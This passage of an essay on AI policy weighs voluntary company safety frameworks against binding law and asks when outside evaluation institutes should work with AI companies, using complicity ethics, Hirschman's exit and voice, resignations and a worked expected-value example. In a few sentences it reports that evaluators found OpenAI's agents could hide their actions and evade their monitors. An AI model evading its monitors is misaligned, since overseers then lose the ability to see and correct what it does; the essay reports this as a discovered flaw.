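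The path from frameworks to law also affected which harms the rules cover. Company frameworks dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Early drafts of the European code also required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final version left this out of the compulsory list, though other parts of the AI Act do address discrimination. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 uses the same figures. Voluntary safety work seems to have prepared legislators to regulate the dangers it had studied. Ethics researchers had no equivalent of the company frameworks for legislators to copy.

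In both American states, the duties that became law were mostly ones the leading companies had already accepted, while more burdensome duties were dropped. This is good evidence that voluntary practice makes it easier to pass a law requiring similar practices. It doesn't show that the voluntary frameworks caused the stricter duties to be dropped, because the companies and their investors were also lobbying hard against the stricter versions of the bills.

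### The White House accord and the proposals in Congress

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks more like a substitute for law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to put controls on their models, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and he called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

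But the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Such a statement doesn't commit a government to anything. The Biden commitments contained a similar one, and Congress passed no general law on advanced AI afterward. Still, future legislators can cite these statements when they propose binding rules.

The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials in charge of the accord, has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it still told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed with the companies that they would form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by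 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord also doesn't apply to companies that didn't sign it, such as Microsoft and Amazon. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, describes the result of voluntary governance as "a floor that binds only the signatories". The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has the same limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines.

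If the accord had satisfied Congress, one would expect less interest in legislation afterwards. Instead, by 4 December members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
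- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended.

The draft SAFE AI Act would legally require embedded evaluation, though by government staff instead of nonprofits. It appeared less than three months after Amodei offered such evaluation voluntarily. METR and the other evaluators are learning what access the work requires and how companies limit it, and legislators could use that knowledge to write the rules. Congress may not pass the draft, and even if it did, most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

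| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Penalty for a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; signing its code of practice is optional | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None of its own |
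| Paris Call | Voluntary | None of its own |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | None unless Congress passes them |

### Comparisons that could separate the two effects

Companies often adopt voluntary safety measures when they expect regulation, so these measures and new laws would appear together even if the measures delayed the laws. A simple comparison of industries with and without voluntary measures therefore can't show what laws legislators would have passed if companies had done no safety work.

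Comparing Europe with the United States avoids part of this problem. Both received much the same promises from the same companies and had access to the same frameworks, but Europe passed a binding law and Congress did not. The promises therefore can't be enough to prevent legislation, and something else, such as party politics or the wish to protect a domestic industry, must explain much of the difference. The promises might still have delayed or weakened legislation in both places, and a comparison of two cases can't rule that out.

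The history of the nuclear industry suggests that it matters whether regulation or voluntary safety work comes first. When American power companies set up their own inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, there was already a federal regulator that could close a plant. The industry could therefore add to public supervision but had little chance of replacing it, and the two bodies have worked alongside each other for decades. AI companies built their safety programmes first, and American legislators are now deciding how much binding law to add.

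Comparing bills on different subjects within one legislature would be more informative. AI companies have promised much about weapons and hacking but far less about, for example, the effects of heavy chatbot use. If voluntary work delays law, bills on subjects with many promises should advance more slowly, or lose more of their requirements, than bills on subjects with few, once researchers adjust for public concern about each subject. Researchers would have to choose the subjects and the important provisions in advance.

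An experiment with legislative staff would be quicker. Researchers could tell one group nothing about embedded evaluators, a second that two AI companies admit them, and a third that every leading company does, then ask all three whether they support compulsory evaluation, approval before release and a pause in training. Malhotra's results predict that the third group would be the least interested in the strictest rules. If that group were also the most willing to make evaluation compulsory, both mechanisms, delay and preparation, would be at work, and critics and defenders would have to argue about which of those laws the public needs.

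## When an institute should work with a company and when it should refuse

An institute invited to work with an AI company must decide without knowing whether its work would delay a law or help prepare one. If it accepts, it may prevent some harm, but it may also make the company look better supervised than it is. If it refuses, someone less careful may accept instead. Philosophers have asked when someone who helps a wrongdoer shares the blame, and social scientists have asked when people should leave an organisation whose conduct they dislike.

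### Complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin analysed the first question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, a person is complicit in someone else's wrong if she knowingly contributes to it, even if she doesn't want it to happen. How much blame she bears depends on several things, of which these matter most here:

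- *Contribution.* Her act must help to bring the wrong about, or at least be the kind of act that could. Mere association with the wrongdoer isn't enough.
- *Knowledge.* She must have known, or been in a position to know, that she was contributing and that the act she contributed to was wrong.
- *Centrality.* She bears more blame the more the wrong depended on her help.

Complicity in this sense is a reason against an action, but it doesn't settle whether to take it. Médecins Sans Frontières faced this problem in 1994, when militias that had taken part in the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in Zaire and lived off the aid. Its French section left that November, while other sections stayed for months because the refugees needed doctors. All of them knew they had been helping the militias, but they disagreed about whether the good they did outweighed that harm.

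An AI institute would be complicit if it contributed to roughly the wrong that the strong claim describes, in which a company uses the institute's credibility to escape rules that the public needs. If the strong claim is false, there may be no such wrong to contribute to, so an accusation of complicity needs evidence about what companies and legislators do.

Corinne Cath and Os Keyes describe their own contributions in a chapter of the collection that Phan and colleagues edited. In 2019 Keyes won a Microsoft fellowship that paid three years of tuition and salary and let Keyes choose what to research. Keyes wants facial recognition abolished, and testified to the Washington state legislature in favour of regulating it. Microsoft took the opposing side, arguing among other things that it could deal with the technology's biases itself by involving diverse experts from marginalised communities,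 or, as Keyes puts it, "people like me".

Keyes bears little blame by Lepora and Goodin's standards. The company's lawyer had never heard of Keyes and would have made the same argument without Keyes, who was surprised by it. An institute that accepts such money now has less excuse for being surprised. METR's contribution is also more central than Keyes's, because Amodei named METR when he promised to admit evaluators, and the promise would have been harder to believe without a group of that standing.

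Aral Balkan takes a harder line in *Ethics as PR (or the ‘Some Very Good People Work There!’ Fallacy)*, comparing an AI ethicist at Google to an environmental ethicist at ExxonMobil. He thinks that the more admirable such people are, the more legitimacy they give their employer, and that they can't change a company whose business model is unethical. If he is right that they can't, nothing offsets their complicity. But OpenAI slowed its Astra model because of its own staff's tests, so insiders can sometimes change important decisions, even if they don't change the business model.

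### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave, so voice usually works best while exit is still possible. But the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics.

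Hirschman also considered officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. Speaking up made them feel better, but everyone could predict their objections and discounted them. They put off resigning because they hoped to prevent something worse. An evaluator whose warnings a company politely receives every quarter could end up in the same position.

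Leaving an organisation can't protect people from some of the things it does. Someone who quits an AI company for fear of a catastrophe will still suffer the catastrophe if it happens. Hirschman thought people in this position should consider leaving in protest and continuing to fight from outside, which makes exit a kind of voice.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Chief executives signed it too, and Fortune (2026) noted that it didn't ask any company to slow down at that time. The letter was therefore mild dissent, though employees can now hold their employers to it.

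Cath and Keyes don't think either refusing or accepting is right in general. Refusal is easier for a tenured professor than for a doctoral student, and universities have moral problems of their own. A scholar could take a company's money and criticise it anyway, but funders would notice after a grant or two, and the scholar's students might suffer for it. Cath and Keyes prefer what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls feminist refusal. Their version treats both accepting and refusing as tactics. A researcher might join a project for a limited purpose, study the limits the company sets as part of the research, and keep reconsidering the decision with trusted colleagues.

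This approach keeps open the option of leaving, as Hirschman would advise, but it is easy to abuse because anyone can describe staying as a tactic. Cath and Keyes rely on candid friends to notice when that happens, but friends who work on the same project may be no more willing to leave it.

### The case for engagement

People who favour working with AI companies usually rely on three premises: access gives an institute knowledge, its presence changes the company's decisions, and a careful company raises its rivals' standards.

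**Access gives knowledge.** Cath joined research projects for large social media companies during the doctorate she began in 2016, partly to see how they made decisions. Staff trusted the senior academics she worked with, so they spoke more freely than they would have to a stranger. She still believes what she learned improved her criticism of the industry. But she couldn't write explicitly about all of it, and she now thinks such research also helps companies answer their critics. What an institute learns inside a company benefits the public only if the institute can publish it or get the company to act on it.

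**Working with a company can change its decisions.** METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that let OpenAI's agents hide their actions, and OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its safeguards. But an institute should count only changes that the company wouldn't soon have made by itself. It may also have no influence over how the company makes most of its money. Cath suggested several times that her projects should examine the companies' collection of personal data. Her senior colleagues told her that the funding had no strings attached, but that "we will not tell them to change the business model."

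According to Cath, the companies didn't need to forbid the subject because they tended to invite academics who would avoid it. She and Keyes combined several experiences into each story, so their chapter shows how this kind of influence can work but not how common it is.

**A careful company raises its rivals' standards.** OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Amodei says that competitors adopt responsible practices when they lose recruits for lacking them. A careful company might also improve the law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it was now time for binding rules like those for aircraft. If this premise is true, an institute that helps Anthropic indirectly improves the whole industry. Anthropic's weak draft bill of October is a reason to doubt the premise.

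Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, gives another. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* describes a letter in which Zarkesh told former colleagues that a company can't easily lead others by example after alienating them. Zarkesh criticised Amodei for seeming to dismiss an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. Conversations since leaving had persuaded Zarkesh that the view of Sam Altman they had held at Anthropic was "far too cynical". Zarkesh praised Anthropic's research and its altruistic staff, but warned that building frontier models while treating competitors as adversaries could, in some circumstances, make the whole field less safe.

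Companies do sometimes copy rivals they dislike. OpenAI and Anthropic were already competitors when safety frameworks spread from one to the other. But publishing a framework is easy, whereas a company will hesitate to slow down unless it believes its rivals will too. Zarkesh's point about trust therefore matters most for the standards that are hardest for companies to adopt. An institute may be better able than any company to build that trust, provided it works with several of them. If it works only with Anthropic, OpenAI has less reason to listen to it.

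### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019. It said then that it hoped to help create and enforce ways to hold companies accountable, and that ethical principles could "only be a first step" towards binding safeguards. It had some experience with such principles, because its employee Fanny Hidvegi sat on the European expert group whose guidelines disappointed Metzinger.

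Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in a public letter that civil society had an ever smaller role in the partnership. It had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect that the partnership's publications would take that position. More governments were becoming open to bans, and Access Now preferred to put its effort into pursuing them.

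Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited a competition to detect deepfakes in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part. She said work on fairness had influenced how companies handled such problems internally, but declined to name those involved. She also said the partnership hadn't taken a position on facial recognition because it chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

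Lyons had a point, since two years is a short time to change an industry. But a company gives up little by joining a competition, and outsiders couldn't verify any influence on unnamed companies. Nonprofits and similar groups made up more than half of the partnership's hundred or so members, but that evidently hadn't given them much power over the companies.

The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were also members, and all three led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition. Membership didn't silence them, so Access Now could have stayed and kept campaigning. But it would still have spent time on meetings and lent its name to the partnership. The partnership rarely revealed which members had worked on a policy paper, so a reader could easily have assumed that Access Now agreed with a paper it had no part in.

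### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he contributed more directly to the models than an evaluator does. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

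Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also rejected the reasoning that keeps many safety staff in their jobs. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down.

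Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, interviewed in a programme carried by TPT, thought the warning drew wide attention because Coxon was quitting the industry and had nothing more to gain from it. The blogger paddo (2026) argues instead, in *I Agree With Jacob*, that it spread further than earlier resignations because people still inside the companies confirmed what Coxon said. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million people, and a resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million, whereas Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

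Coxon's exit gave Hubinger a much larger audience, and readers had more reason to believe Coxon because Hubinger had stayed. Neither of them would probably have had the same effect alone.

Anthropic's first official response was that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Within days, Amodei published his proposal for pacing the frontier and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He agreed with Coxon about the problem but wanted companies to slow down without halting training, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. In paddo's view, agreeing "cost nothing and changed nothing" but let Amodei keep control of the response.

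That judgement came too early, because METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by October. But nobody outside the company knows whether the resignation hastened the arrangement. By agreeing, Amodei also turned an accusation against Anthropic into support for its own plan. A company can do this with almost any criticism that doesn't specify what the company must do.

The resignation also affected politicians. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that within two days, members of both parties called for new rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Congress. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development, but he had proposed restrictions before. Still, a resignation seems at least able to increase the pressure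 for legislation, which critics say staying reduces.

### Institutes that stay outside

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she left Google. Nonprofit foundations fund it, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations at its launch. Cath and Keyes cite it as an example of the independent places that critical research needs.

One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid-era segregation persists in South African towns. DAIR later helped data workers, the people who label training data and moderate content, investigate and publish accounts of their working conditions. Neither project needed an AI company's permission, and data workers may well speak more openly to researchers who don't rely on the workers' employers for access. The premise that access gives knowledge is therefore false for some important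 questions. The AI Now Institute's work on corporate power similarly depends more on public records and people's experience than on unreleased models.

Staying outside companies has drawbacks. DAIR couldn't have discovered that OpenAI's agents were able to evade their monitors, because the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. DAIR also needs foundations to renew its grants, and foundations have their own priorities. Cath and Keyes warn against assuming that an organisation benefits a community merely because it is a nonprofit. They advise funders who want deeper change to look beyond universities and established charities to community groups that don't promise large results.

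### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that working with a company would give an institute a 30% chance of averting an accident that would do 10 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.30 × 10 = 3 units. But the institute's presence would also reassure legislators, reducing the chance of a law worth 200 units by two percentage points. The expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4 units, so the institute should refuse.

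In general, an institute should join if *pH* > *dL*. Here *p* is the chance that access averts the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *d* is the fall in the chance of the law, and *L* is what the law would be worth. Small changes in the terms or the circumstances can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Gain from access | Loss from the weaker chance of a law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | −1, refuse |
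| Chance of the law falls by only one point | 3 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 | +1, join |
| A right to publish raises the chance of averting harm to 50% | 0.50 × 10 = 5 | 4 | +1, join |
| Both changes | 5 | 2 | +3, join |

With the original 30% chance, joining does as much good as harm if it lowers the law's chance of passing by 1.5 percentage points. No existing study can show whether the actual drop would be one point or two. The experiments on voluntary regulation measured people's opinions about other industries, not the odds that a legislature would pass an AI bill. So the calculation will seldom settle whether to join, but it helps show which contract terms are worth pressing for.

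It also shows where critics and defenders disagree. Balkan in effect sets *p* near zero, which always makes refusing the better choice. Someone who thinks that evaluators have no effect on legislation sets *d* at zero, so they should always favour joining. If an institute's findings help legislators write a law, *d* is negative and there is no trade-off.

### What the sum leaves out

An institute might argue that if it refuses, a weaker one will accept. If the weaker one would have a 20% chance of averting the accident and would reassure legislators just as much, the better institute adds one unit by joining and does no extra damage to the law. The arithmetic is correct, but every institute that thinks itself better than the next can use it, so the company will always find a willing partner.

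The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, whom Balkan quotes, had a similar worry about research funding when she said she would refuse Google's money. She argued that one scholar might keep her funding from affecting her work, but if many take money from the same place, the whole field will shift towards work that serves the funder.

The same thing can happen with access. In the case where each institute reduces the law's chance by one point, an institute that joins alone gains 3 units and loses 2. If five join and their chances of averting the accident are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. Together they gain 8.3 units and lose 10. Joining was a good decision for each institute considered alone, but the third to join already does more harm than good, so the public would have been better off if most had stayed out. Institutes therefore need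 to know who else has accepted before they decide.

The calculation also leaves out integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection to utilitarianism in 1973 with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. Judged only by the consequences, accepting seems right. Williams thought this overlooked George's special responsibility for his own actions, and that nobody can ask him to treat his deepest commitments as just one more factor in the calculation. An institute that exists to oppose concentrated corporate power could reasonably refuse a company's invitation on these grounds, even if the calculation slightly favoured accepting.

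Williams's argument is less useful to an institute whose purpose is to prevent accidents. For such an institute, integrity may mean working wherever it can prevent them, and refusing mainly to protect its reputation would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

Keyes noticed a personal drawback that is also missing from the sum. The Microsoft fellowship gave Keyes clever and kind colleagues, but spending time with them left less time for the communities that had inspired the research. An institute could lose touch with its critics in the same way, without anyone at the company intending it.

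### The terms that matter most

**A right to publish** most affects how much harm an institute can avert. A company can ignore a private warning without consequence, but it has a reason to fix a problem that others will soon read about. If the company must keep some evidence secret, the institute should at least be able to say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, as some of the 2026 agreements allow. Publishing good findings can also increase the company's legitimacy, but people can then see what it has earned credit for.

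An institute is more likely to notice and report a fault if its funding doesn't depend on its findings. It should also be able to survive without the company's money, free computing and model access. If it would have to dismiss half its staff when the company withdrew, it can't credibly threaten to leave, and by Hirschman's reasoning the company has less reason to listen.

An institute should also write down, before it starts, what would make it leave. If a company ignores every finding for a year, the chance of averting harm has fallen close to zero, while the company still benefits from the institute's presence. But by then the institute has staff whose jobs depend on the project, and, like Johnson's officials, it can always find a reason to wait longer.

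Accountable Tech (2020) and other advocacy groups tried to impose such a condition from outside. When Facebook announced that its Oversight Board wouldn't begin work until late autumn, just before the American election, they urged five of its members to demand real authority immediately or resign publicly. The members stayed. They might have found the demand harder to dismiss if they had set a similar condition when they joined. A useful condition specifies a date and an event that outsiders can observe. For example, an institute could announce that if it reports a serious fault in a model and the company releases the model without fixing the fault or publishing its reasons for not doing so, the institute will leave, and will explain its departure within a month.

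**A ban on using the institute's name in promotion** reduces the harm to the law's chance of passing. In the worked example, if the ban meant that chance fell by one percentage point instead of two, it would save 2 units, as much as the right to publish adds. The company should still be free to disclose the arrangement, since a secret one would be worse, but it shouldn't cite the institute in advertising, a share offering or lobbying against a bill.

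The evaluators' letter of September 2026 sets five conditions, which cover publication and money but not leaving or promotion. A company that takes outside scrutiny seriously would lose little by accepting terms on all four subjects, so a refusal is some evidence that it doesn't. If the company won't allow any form of publication, the institute should usually refuse to work with it, because the institute would be supplying reassurance that nobody can check.

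A clause about the institute's name can't stop journalists from mentioning the institute, and it wouldn't have helped Keyes, because Microsoft's lawyer referred only to a type of expert. But an institute can tell legislators that its presence in a company is no substitute for a law. Keyes gave evidence in favour of regulating facial recognition while Microsoft was paying for Keyes's doctorate.
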